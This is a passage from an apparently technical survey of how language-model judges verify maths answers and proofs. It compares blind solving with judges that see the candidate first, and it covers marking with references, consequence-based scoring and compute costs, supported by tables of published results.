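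The verifier may also be unable to find a proof. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 attempts at 145 competition problems by three strong models of the time. Experts marked them from 0 to 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even the best model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. A verifier at that level would usually commit to a faulty proof of its own, and committing first did not help the weakest of Zhou's judges, which likewise committed to faulty programs.

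Solving the problem isn't always enough to mark a proof either. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *RefGrader* that a verifier may solve a problem one way and still be unable to tell how much progress an unfinished proof has made using a different approach. For example, solving a geometry problem using coordinates gives a verifier little idea whether an argument about angles was one step from the end or could never have worked.

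### A verifier told not to solve

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, took the opposite approach to commit-first. A model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then checks the proof and lists its faults. The model may review this list and remove any mistaken items before it revises the proof and has it checked again. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

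The checking prompt tells the model to verify the proof, not solve the problem, and not to correct errors or fill gaps. The model must check each step and classify any fault as one of two kinds. A *critical error* is a false statement or a fallacy, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D (5 > 4 and 10 > 1 would give −5 > 3). The verifier then ignores everything that depends on the error and checks the rest. A *justification gap* is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The verifier notes the gap, assumes the step is true and continues.

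A good argument for this design is that checking whether one line follows from the last can be much easier than finding the whole proof, and the models in *Hard2Verify* did catch some of their own mistakes. A verifier that solves as it reads may also fill in a missing step and then credit the candidate for it. But under this design the verifier has no independent solution to compare the proof with, which is how GPT-4 came to repeat a chatbot's miscount in 2023.

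The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When each model instead picked the best of 32 attempts, the scores were 32%, 21% and 38%, respectively. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, also ran the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a contest for university students. The system scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

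These results are weak evidence about anchoring, because they don't isolate the verifier's effect. The system also gave the models more time to think. Gemini nearly always used up its 32,768 thinking tokens on the first attempt, and the improvement step gave it a second allowance. Huang and Yang give no figures for the verifier's accuracy, only their impression that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes complains about trivial gaps. It must have caught some errors, because they found that a random selection of first drafts was poor, and a verifier that approved everything would have let such drafts through. To test for anchoring, they would have to run the same system with a verifier that attempts the problem before reading the proof.

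The five checks also protect less than they seem to, because an error convincing enough to have a 90% chance of passing each check will pass all five 59% of the time. The model keeps revising its proof until it passes, which tends to select convincing errors, much as choosing the best of 16 programs did in Zhou's experiment.

### Finding the first mistake with the solution in hand

A correct solution ought to make a verifier's work much easier, as it did for questions with short answers. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* by asking six models to identify the first wrong step in faulty solutions. The solutions were 1,002 attempts at grade-school problems from the VtG dataset and 2,077 longer attempts at harder problems from PRM800K.

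In one problem, a space station has three identical cylinders and 72 rooms in total. Each cylinder has 12 bedrooms and 7 bathrooms, and the other rooms are kitchens. How many kitchens are there? The reference solution divides 72 by 3 to get 24 rooms per cylinder, subtracts 19 to get 5 kitchens, and multiplies by 3 to get 15. The student writes x for the kitchens in one cylinder, solves 57 + 3x = 72 to get x = 5, and gives 5 as the total. The student's only mistake is in the last step, but a verifier that compares the two solutions line by line finds a difference at the start, because the student never calculates the 24 rooms per cylinder.

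Srivatsa and colleagues suspected that this poor alignment was the problem. They therefore had each model use the reference to rewrite the student's solution, keeping the student's method and changing only what was wrong. The model then received this corrected version in place of the reference. The table shows how often each model found the first wrong step:

| Model | VtG: no solution | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected version | PRM800K: no solution | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
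|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 50% | 61% | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 58% | 64% | 24% | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45% | 30% | 19% | 22% | 29% | 21% |
| Random guess | 18% | – | – | 10% | – | – |

Even with the correct solution, none of these 2024 models found more than about two thirds of the first mistakes in grade-school arithmetic, though newer models would probably do better. The corrected version helped most on the harder problems and for the weakest model. Some of the gain may come from the extra call, because a model that corrects the solution properly must already have found the mistake.

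Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained to solve problems, did worse on both sets with the corrected version than with no solution. In one problem, James turned 27 three years ago, and in five years Matt will be twice James's age. James will then be 35 and Matt 70, so Matt is 65 now. The student doubled Matt's age instead of James's and wrote 2(x + 5) = 35. Qwen's "correction" was x + 5 = 35/2, which repeats the mistake, followed by several contradictory steps that ended at 65. Given only the problem, Qwen solved it correctly. The student's equation seems to have anchored it, and it then worked backwards from the reference answer. Srivatsa and colleagues report that this happened often but give no figure.

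A model's ability to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it would find the mistake. In a classifier trained to predict successful error location, the model's own success on the problem accounted for only about 1% of the prediction. The alignment between the two solutions mattered most, at 18%. These shares are rough, because the classifier fitted its data almost perfectly, which suggests that it partly memorised them. Every solution in the experiment contained a mistake, so the results concern only where a verifier looks, not whether it would have accepted the solution.

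### Marking proofs with and without a reference

Ma and colleagues compared six models as markers of their 435 proofs. Each model marked with no extra material, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme that assigns points to particular steps, or with both. The table gives the average distance from the experts' mark, in points out of 7:

| Marker | Neither | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
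|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference helped every marker, but the marking scheme helped more. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. The scheme had an advantage partly because the experts marked with it too. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme, its marks moved further from the experts'.

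Without any extra material, all six models gave marks that were too high on average, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 about 1.7 points too many, but it gave those that deserved 5 to 7 about 0.8 points fewer than it did with the reference and scheme. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can't judge how much progress a proof has made. That seems a better explanation than leniency, which should raise all the marks. Some of the pattern is unavoidable, though, because a marker can only err upwards on a proof that deserves 0 and downwards on one that deserves 7.

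Mahdavi and colleagues had a way to deal with poor alignment. They collected many reference solutions to each problem from an online forum, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted these into groups by method, then chose the group closest to the proof it had to mark. In a longer version, it also broke the chosen solution into its main ideas and divided the seven points among them. They measured agreement with human markers by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

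| Method | MathArena proofs | IMO shortlist proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Closest reference | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Closest reference and a marking scheme made from it | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| The same, with points for intermediate results | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Averaging several marks from the simple method gave no consistent improvement, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. But even without a reference, Gemini was good at separating complete proofs from incomplete ones. It was worse at giving partial credit, and hardly ever gave less than 3 points to a proof that made some progress. A user who only wants to know whether a proof is complete may therefore need a reference less than these figures suggest.

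Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad and inserted subtle errors, each matched to a deduction in the marking scheme, to produce 48 proofs. Two experts' marks agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76. The best of 14 models marking without a reference or scheme reached 0.53, even when it marked each proof 16 times and gave its most frequent mark. Giving the models both raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and no model reached 0.70.

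Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the reference. Ospanov and colleagues found that such models often failed to follow it and invented content instead. The faulty proofs' resemblance to the reference may also have misled some models, since each is an edited copy of it. On a larger set that Claude Opus 4.6 made in a similar way, Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched off gave 3.2 points too many with the reference and scheme, but only 0.6 too many without them. Training on such examples cut the excess with the reference and scheme from 3.2 points to 0.3.

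References for proofs also need more careful instructions than references for short answers. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) says that the reference is not necessarily the only valid solution and that the marking scheme is advice. In MathArena's current practice, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), three leading models mark each proof. If their marks are within a point of one another, MathArena takes the lowest, because it has found such judges too generous. It also found that small wording problems in the marking schemes often misled the judges.

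Findings differ on whether cheaper models judge proofs well enough. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rejected three of them as judges because they were inaccurate or favoured the proofs of particular models. A few months later, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models matched leading ones on pass-or-fail verdicts. Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority made acceptances more reliable but meant that fewer correct proofs were accepted.

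### How much structure a marker needs

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 study of competition mathematics, found that letting a judge reason freely step by step before its verdict made no significant difference to its agreement with human marks and often made its marks less consistent. Reasoning in a fixed structure often improved agreement, particularly for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

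More elaborate methods, including debates between models and the Chain-of-Verification method of Dhuliawala and colleagues, did worse than simpler ones. The most reliable method was a single prompt that told the model to compare the student's solution explicitly with a reference. It ranked in the top three on all five models and first on three of them.

*Mixture of Graders* tested 13 methods and found that explicit comparison was the best on average, but another method was better for 76% of problems. That figure is weak evidence for choosing a method for each problem, because if all 13 were equally good and differed only by chance, another method would beat any fixed choice 92% of the time (12 in 13). Stronger evidence is that a small model trained to pick a method from the problem and its reference reduced the squared error of the marks by up to 28%.

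Ospanov and colleagues used structure differently, by having the model first write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7. The model then rates how fair these defences are, returning most often to marks whose defences have been rated well or that it has rarely examined. Because it defends every mark, no single suggestion should dominate. With Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with the experts was 0.63, compared with 0.50 for the best alternative, but the method made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also needs a reference and a marking scheme, which rarely exist for new mathematics.

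### Judging a solution by its consequences

For research problems there may be no reference, and the verifier may have no hope of solving the problem itself. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, therefore test a candidate solution indirectly. They put it in a model's prompt as a worked example, ask the model to solve related problems with known answers, and count how often it succeeds. With n related problems and T attempts at each, the score of a candidate C is:

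U(C) = correct attempts with C in the prompt / (n × T)

The idea is that a correct solution contains a method that works on similar problems, while a wrong one is less help or does harm. The jacket candidate, for example, treats the rise and the cut as cancelling out. A related problem might be a bag that costs 60 pounds, rises by 50% and then falls by 50%. The right answer is 45, but a model that follows the candidate will get 60, which doesn't match the answer key. This way of scoring uses anchoring, because the more the candidate misleads the model, the lower the candidate's score.

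Son and colleagues collected 70 research-level problems from mathematics faculty, who also wrote up to two easier variants of each. One problem asks for a number associated with a symmetry group, D₈. A wrong solution correctly reduces the problem to counting one kind of object, but then counts another kind and gets 170 instead of 11,504. A related problem asks the same question about another group, E₇, and a model that copies this mistake will get a wrong number there too.

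Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by models, four of them correct and five wrong. Four open models scored these solutions in two ways, first as ordinary judges giving marks from 1 to 10, then by consequences. They made 64 attempts with each method to keep the computation similar. In the table, "top choice" is how often the highest-scoring solution was correct, and "ranking" (the AUC) is the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one, with partial credit for ties. The last column shows how often the expert's solution scored higher than the average of the wrong ones.

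| Model | Top choice: judge → consequences | Ranking: judge → consequences | Expert's solution wins: judge → consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% → 76.3% | 71.4% → 79.6% | 49% → 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% → 74.6% | 69.0% → 79.2% | 53% → 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% → 73.4% | 69.5% → 71.4% | 67% → 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% → 75.8% | 65.8% → 76.2% | 47% → 86% |

GPT-OSS-120B's nine-point gain in top choices amounts to only about six of the 70 problems, so on its own much of it could be chance. But all four models improved on all three measures. The gains were largest for the experts' solutions, which are often terse. Son and colleagues suggest that ordinary judges prefer the longer, more conventional style of model-written solutions, whereas a related problem tests only whether the method works.

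The advantage was also greatest on the problems that were hardest for the model. As problems got harder, the gap between an ordinary judge's marks for correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply. The gap in the consequence scores held up, even on problems that the model almost never solved in 64 attempts. Both methods still distinguished correct from wrong solutions to some extent on those problems, which is further evidence that a model can sometimes check solutions to problems it can't solve.

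The method gives fewer high scores to wrong solutions, but also to correct ones. As a judge, Qwen3-235B gave above-average marks to 90% of correct solutions written by models and 53% of wrong ones, a difference of 37 points. When solutions were scored by consequences, 52% of the correct ones and at most 14% of the wrong ones were above average, a difference of at least 38 points. For this model, the method therefore mostly raised the standard for a high score rather than improving how well the scores separated correct solutions from wrong ones.

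Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had rated above average as a judge but below average when it scored them by their consequences. About 71% left out steps that a reader would need, 69% contained faulty reasoning, and 31% relied on a named result without showing that it applied. A polished argument could plausibly mislead a judge in these ways. But the sample contains only cases in which the consequence-based method was right and the judge was wrong, so it can't show how often the judge is right and the method is wrong.

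On easier problems, the ordinary judge was better. With GPT-OSS-20B on a set of contest problems, the judge's top choice was correct 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the consequence method. The model could often solve the related problems whichever candidate solution it had seen, so its success was little indication of whether the candidate was correct. If the related problems are too hard, the model fails on all of them, which is equally uninformative.

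A wrong solution may also help a model as much as a correct one if its approach is sound and the only error is in the final sum. A solution that merely cites the right theorem may help very little. All the problems in the main experiment had short final answers, so the method is untested on tasks that ask only for a proof.

The hardest part is finding related problems with known answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each expert-written set of a problem, its variants and their solutions. They also tried variants from earlier papers or from Gemini 3 Pro, keeping those for which three leading models agreed on the answer. On these two sets, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 79% and 72% of the time when it chose by consequences, and 43% and 45% of the time when it acted as a judge. But models also decided which candidates counted as correct, so mistakes these models share could affect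 both the answer key and the measured accuracy.

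## What independent solving costs

When a problem has a short answer that can be compared, solving it without seeing the proposed answer greatly reduces false acceptances. However, this takes extra computation and leads the verifier to reject correct answers that it can't reach itself.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 candidates are correct. A blind solver with 80% solve accuracy accepts 480 of them and rejects the other 120. It also makes mistakes on 80 of the 400 problems with wrong candidates. If its mistake matches the candidate's one time in ten, it accepts 8 of those. A show-and-score verifier that accepts 97% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones accepts 582 and 240. The table adds a weaker blind solver:

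| Verifier | Correct accepted | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-score | 582 | 18 | 240 | 71% |
| Blind solver, 80% accurate | 480 | 120 | 8 | 98% |
| Blind solver, 40% accurate | 240 | 360 | 24 | 91% |

The show-and-score rates are close to those of real judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500 problems. A judge picked at random from the eight accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones.

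The better choice depends on which error does more harm. The 80% solver avoids 232 false acceptances and adds 102 false rejections, so it is better unless a false rejection is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false acceptance. The 40% solver avoids 216 false acceptances but adds 342 false rejections, so it is worth using only if a false acceptance is at least 1.6 times as harmful as a false rejection. Someone collecting answers to train a model can usually discard some correct ones without much harm, but in a tutoring program it would be unacceptable to tell 120 out of 600 students that their correct answers are wrong.

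Blind solving is harder to justify when the author is more accurate. If 950 of the 1,000 candidates are correct, the 80% solver prevents 29 false acceptances but adds about 160 false rejections. Blind solving is then worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than five times as harmful as a false rejection.

If people can review some of the answers, blind solving makes their work easier. The 80% solver rejects 512 candidates, and a person who reviews them all can recover the 120 correct ones. Only 8 mistakes then remain among the accepted answers. With show-and-score, a person would have to review all 822 accepted answers to find the 240 mistakes among them.

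### When the author can try again

False rejections also matter less when the author can produce another answer. Iyengar derives a formula for a system that collects N attempts at a problem, submits one of the accepted ones at random, and fails if the verifier accepts none. Where a is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted:

P(success) = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

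The fraction a / s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which limits success however many attempts there are. For the three verifiers above, the formula gives:

| Verifier | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-score | 58% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Blind solver, 80% accurate | 48% | 73% | 92% | 98% |
| Blind solver, 40% accurate | 24% | 42% | 64% | 83% |

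With one attempt, show-and-score is best. With eight, even the 40% solver beats it.

These figures hold only if all problems are equally hard and the solver starts afresh on each attempt, so they are too optimistic for real problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of Iyengar's mathematics problems on an average attempt. If the problems were all equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

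A verifier can lower an agent's success rate by rejecting its only attempt at a problem. Iyengar examined a language model that scores an agent's software fixes without running them. With one fix per problem, the agent's success rate was 32.5%. Discarding every fix that scored below 0.5 reduced it to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the working fixes. Using no verifier worked best with one attempt, a lenient verifier worked best with two, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

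### One more vote

Blind solving amounts to one more vote on the answer. If the same model wrote the original answer and solved the problem blind, a match means only that two of its attempts agreed. Taking the most common answer from many attempts is called *majority voting*, or self-consistency.

Some answers are easier to check than to find, and a vote among independent solvers gives up that advantage. A solver that factors 8,051 by trying the primes in order needs 23 divisions, ending with 83. Checking the candidate 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A solver that hasn't seen the candidate may make a mistake in one of the divisions and reject the correct factors, which it could have confirmed by multiplying them.

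Lu and colleagues compared this advantage across their nine sets of problems. It was large for Sudoku and for 3SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Both take a long time to solve but little time to check. Mathematical word problems and competition problems also benefited. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it, so factual recall questions benefited less, and blind solving loses the least of this advantage on them.

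Sudoku and 3SAT problems can also have several valid solutions, so requiring an exact match with the blind solver's answer can reject a correct candidate even when the solver is also correct. Programs can check Sudoku, 3SAT and factoring without a language model, so the loss matters more for problems in words, which only a model or a person can check.

*Selecting or Solving?* measures how much a verifier gains from seeing candidates. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers to each of 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos. Other models then watched the videos and answered the same questions, once with the eight candidates in view and once without. (Adding the reported gain to the solo accuracy gives the two InternVL3 figures in the last column.)

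| Verifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% |

Seeing the candidates raised the weakest verifier's score by 19 points and the strongest's by only 2.5, so hiding them would lower weak verifiers' scores the most. But a majority vote over the eight candidates scored 58.9% without any verifier, and only GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark beat that.

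A gain from seeing candidates doesn't show that a verifier checked them. Phi-3.5-Vision would have gained 26 points by ignoring the video and copying the most common candidate. On another set of questions, Qwen3.5-27B judged its own eight answers and chose the most common one 95% of the time.

Seeing candidates can also slightly reduce accuracy. On TempCompass, a set of questions about the order and timing of events in videos, Muse Spark was about one point less accurate with the candidates than without them. Asking Muse Spark without the other model would also have used less compute.

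### Mistakes the author and solver share

The 1,000-candidate example assumes that the solver is equally accurate whether the author was right or wrong, but models tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose the solver still has 80% accuracy overall, but solves 95% of the problems that the author solved and 57.5% of those that the author failed. It then rejects 30 correct candidates instead of 120, but makes mistakes on 170 of the 400 problems with wrong candidates instead of 80. If one in ten of those mistakes matches the candidate, it accepts 17 wrong answers, and if half of them match, it accepts 85.

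Using a model from another developer doesn't remove the problem. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 mathematics problems. On 38 of those problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. The same problems tend to be hard for both models, but a false acceptance requires both to give the same wrong answer, and these results don't show that they do.

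More votes from the same model don't help when its most common answer is wrong. With thousands of attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but majority voting stayed at about 43% accuracy.

Lu and colleagues tested whether verifiers are more lenient towards models whose solutions resemble their own. They turned the solutions of 12 models into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured how similar each model's solutions were to the verifier's. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within model families and across them.

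They also measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. In the 1,000-candidate example, the gain is 11 points for show-and-score and 38 for the 80% solver. Across model families, the gain fell as the similarity between the verifier and the answer-writing model rose. Reasoning training reduced the gain when Qwen models checked their own answers, but increased it when they checked answers from other families.

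One possible reason is that models trained to reason already check their work as they solve. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes that survive these checks are probably the ones the same model is least likely to catch the next time. But a phrase count is a rough measure, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

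The verifiers in this study saw the candidate solutions, so the results can't separate shared mistakes from a preference for familiar-looking solutions. Blind solving would remove the preference but not the shared mistakes. A developer choosing a blind solver should therefore measure how often its wrong answers match those of the model being checked, since using a solver from a different model family is only a rough guide to whether their mistakes will differ.

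### Solving and judging at the same cost

Solving a problem can take less computation than judging an answer to it. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured cost with a simple formula. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is:

C = S × (1 + λV)

For their specially trained verifiers, λ was 2, since a check could run to 2,048 tokens and a solution to 1,024. One check could therefore use as much compute as two blind solutions. By contrast, Zhou's scoring judge in the self-play experiment had an eighth of the blind solver's token limit in one comparison.

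Singhi and colleagues used the formula to compare majority voting, which uses all its compute to generate independent solutions, with a form of show-and-score. In the second method, the model reasons about each solution, scores it, and selects the solution with the highest average score. With 16 solutions and 8 checks of each, this takes 16 × (1 + 2 × 8) = 272 units, compared with 16 for a vote over the same solutions.

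| Model and problems | Computation needed to match voting | Best improvement over voting | Computation for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |

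Voting was the better use of a small budget in every case. It stopped improving at about 128 solutions on MATH, so a user with a very large budget had to use the rest for checking. Some of the improvements are tiny. A 1.7% gain on MATH is about two of the 128 problems tested.

Checking helped most on hard problems, such as those from the AIME, a competition for strong school students. Voting can't pick out a rare correct answer when the model's most common answer is wrong, but a verifier that reads the solutions sometimes can.

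The study is about choosing the best of a model's own attempts, not about accepting or rejecting someone else's answer. But it undermines the assumption that show-and-score takes less compute than independent solving. A judge that reasons at length can use more compute than solving the problem would, while one that replies immediately uses little but is less accurate.

More checks don't always help either. In Iyengar's data, replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine judges' verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong MATH-500 answers from 51% to 53%, because a third of those answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine verdicts raised the share of correct final answers by 1 to 5 points. Iyengar therefore recommends choosing the number of solutions and checks by testing on a small set of problems with known answers. Choices made this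 way came within 0.8 points of the best possible one, while every fixed rule tested fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, counted the arithmetic operations that small Qwen3 models used to pick the better of two responses. They tested the models with thinking switched off and on, and tried several ways to improve the version that did not think. For Qwen3-4B on reasoning questions, the results were:

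| Method | Accuracy | Operations relative to a direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 77.1% | 1.00 |
| Three verdicts combined | 77.8% | 3.00 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 79.2% | 8.74 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 1.55 |
| Thinking before the verdict | 96.1% | 2.45 |

Thinking was by far the best use of extra computation here. It was less efficient for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which used 4.28 times as many operations to reach 70.3%. The figure for the reference answer is low partly because it almost certainly leaves out the computation used to write the reference. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so outsiders can't count its operations.

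A thinking judge still sees both responses, so this does not test blind solving. Jayarao and colleagues tested a related influence by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that 90% of people preferred one of the responses. Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 87% of the time without thinking and 92% of the time with it. Thinking made the judge harder to sway with other people's opinions, but the test did not measure whether the responses themselves misled it.

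### Judges trained to solve first

Developers have also trained judges to solve problems within their reasoning. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) prompts its judge to decide whether a request calls for reasoning or is ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem, writes its final answer and then compares two responses with it. Both responses are in the prompt from the start, so this is commit-first.

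Three of the six versions of the judge first learned to imitate explanations written by stronger models. The other three started from models already trained to reason and skipped this step. All six then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for picking the right response and −1 for picking the wrong one. One of the two largest versions, with 32 billion parameters, scored 91.8% on the mathematics questions of RM-Bench, a test for judges, compared with 73% for the best earlier model. On code it scored 74.1%, compared with 63%.

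*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 22,000 pairs of responses, rewarding them mainly for choosing the better one. During training, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers, compare the responses with those answers and recheck their conclusions, usually in about 500 tokens. On pairs of answers to MATH problems, training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 73% to 86%. On GPQA, its accuracy rose only from 61% to 66%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 51% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Training a judge to solve the problem first can't help much when the judge is unable to solve it.

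These gains in accuracy don't show that training made the judges less anchored, because a judge can also improve by getting better at mathematics or at noticing errors in the responses it reads. The rewards also don't require independent solving. When one response is right and the other wrong, a judge that copies the right one into its own solution gets the same reward as a judge that works out the answer. Training does penalise copying the wrong response, so it may reduce anchoring as a side effect.

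Whitehouse and colleagues also report how often a verdict changes when the two responses swap places. For Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench, training that rewarded the judge only for being right in both orders reduced this rate from 37% to 26%. But, as with GPT-4 in 2023, consistent verdicts are not evidence that a judge is free of anchoring.

A more direct test would check whether seeing a wrong response changes the judge's own solution less often after training. The same test would suit *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trains a judge to reason before choosing between two responses it can see.

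### Cheaper schemes

Solving only the problems where the verifier has low confidence would save computation, but it can miss wrong answers that an anchored verifier confidently accepts. Solving only the problems where a show-and-score verifier accepts the candidate answer is safer but saves little, since 822 problems would still need solving in the 1,000-candidate example.

A better scheme might start with a blind solver that needs little compute and use a stronger one only where the first disagrees with the candidate. If the 80% solver went first, 512 candidates would go to the stronger solver. At 95% accuracy, the stronger solver would recover 114 of the 120 correct candidates and accept about 2 more wrong ones, bringing the totals accepted to 594 correct and 10 wrong. This scheme seems to be untested, and the calculation assumes that the solvers make independent mistakes, whereas on real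 problems the stronger solver would tend to fail where the first had failed.

The closest tests are of selective checking rather than selective solving. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) describes a system that calls a verifier only when the next step in a solution is uncertain. It solved 55.2% of MATH problems with an average of 45 calls. Choosing the best of several complete solutions solved 42.4% with 64 calls, and the strongest alternative, which also searched step by step, solved 51.8%. *BudgetVerify* (2026) applies a similar idea to financial questions by varying how deeply it verifies each answer.

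When several candidates already exist, taking a vote among them needs no further model calls. *Selecting or Solving?* recommends measuring the vote's accuracy on a labelled sample before using a verifier. No verifier in the study beat a vote that was right more than about 87% of the time. Below that level, the paper advises trying a stronger model from another family and, if it doesn't beat the vote, using either the vote or the stronger model's own answer. This advice is based on few sets of questions, and on one of them neither of the two strong verifiers beat a vote that was right only 73% of the time.

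Stopping early also saves computation. Iyengar simulated programming problems with a few public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first accepted program used 5% to 25% less of the budget, with about the same success rate. A blind solver could likewise stop at the first match.

When there are many candidates for the same problem, the simplest way to reduce the work of blind solving is to solve the problem once and reuse the solution. With 16 candidates, this takes one solution and 16 comparisons, whereas show-and-score takes 16 verdicts. Lin and colleagues used one answer from each judge as the reference for three candidates, and Gozel used one solution throughout each run, but neither compared this with solving the problem again for every candidate.

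If the verifier reuses one solution to check every candidate and that solution is wrong, it rejects all the correct answers to that problem, and more attempts by the author can't help. In the earlier example with four attempts, the 80% solver would succeed about 78% of the time with one reused solution, compared with 92% with a fresh solution for each attempt.

Five solutions per problem would still be far fewer than 16. If the solver had an 80% chance of being right on each attempt at every problem, a majority of the five would be right 94% of the time. If it always solved the same 80% of problems and always failed the rest, the four extra solutions would not improve accuracy.
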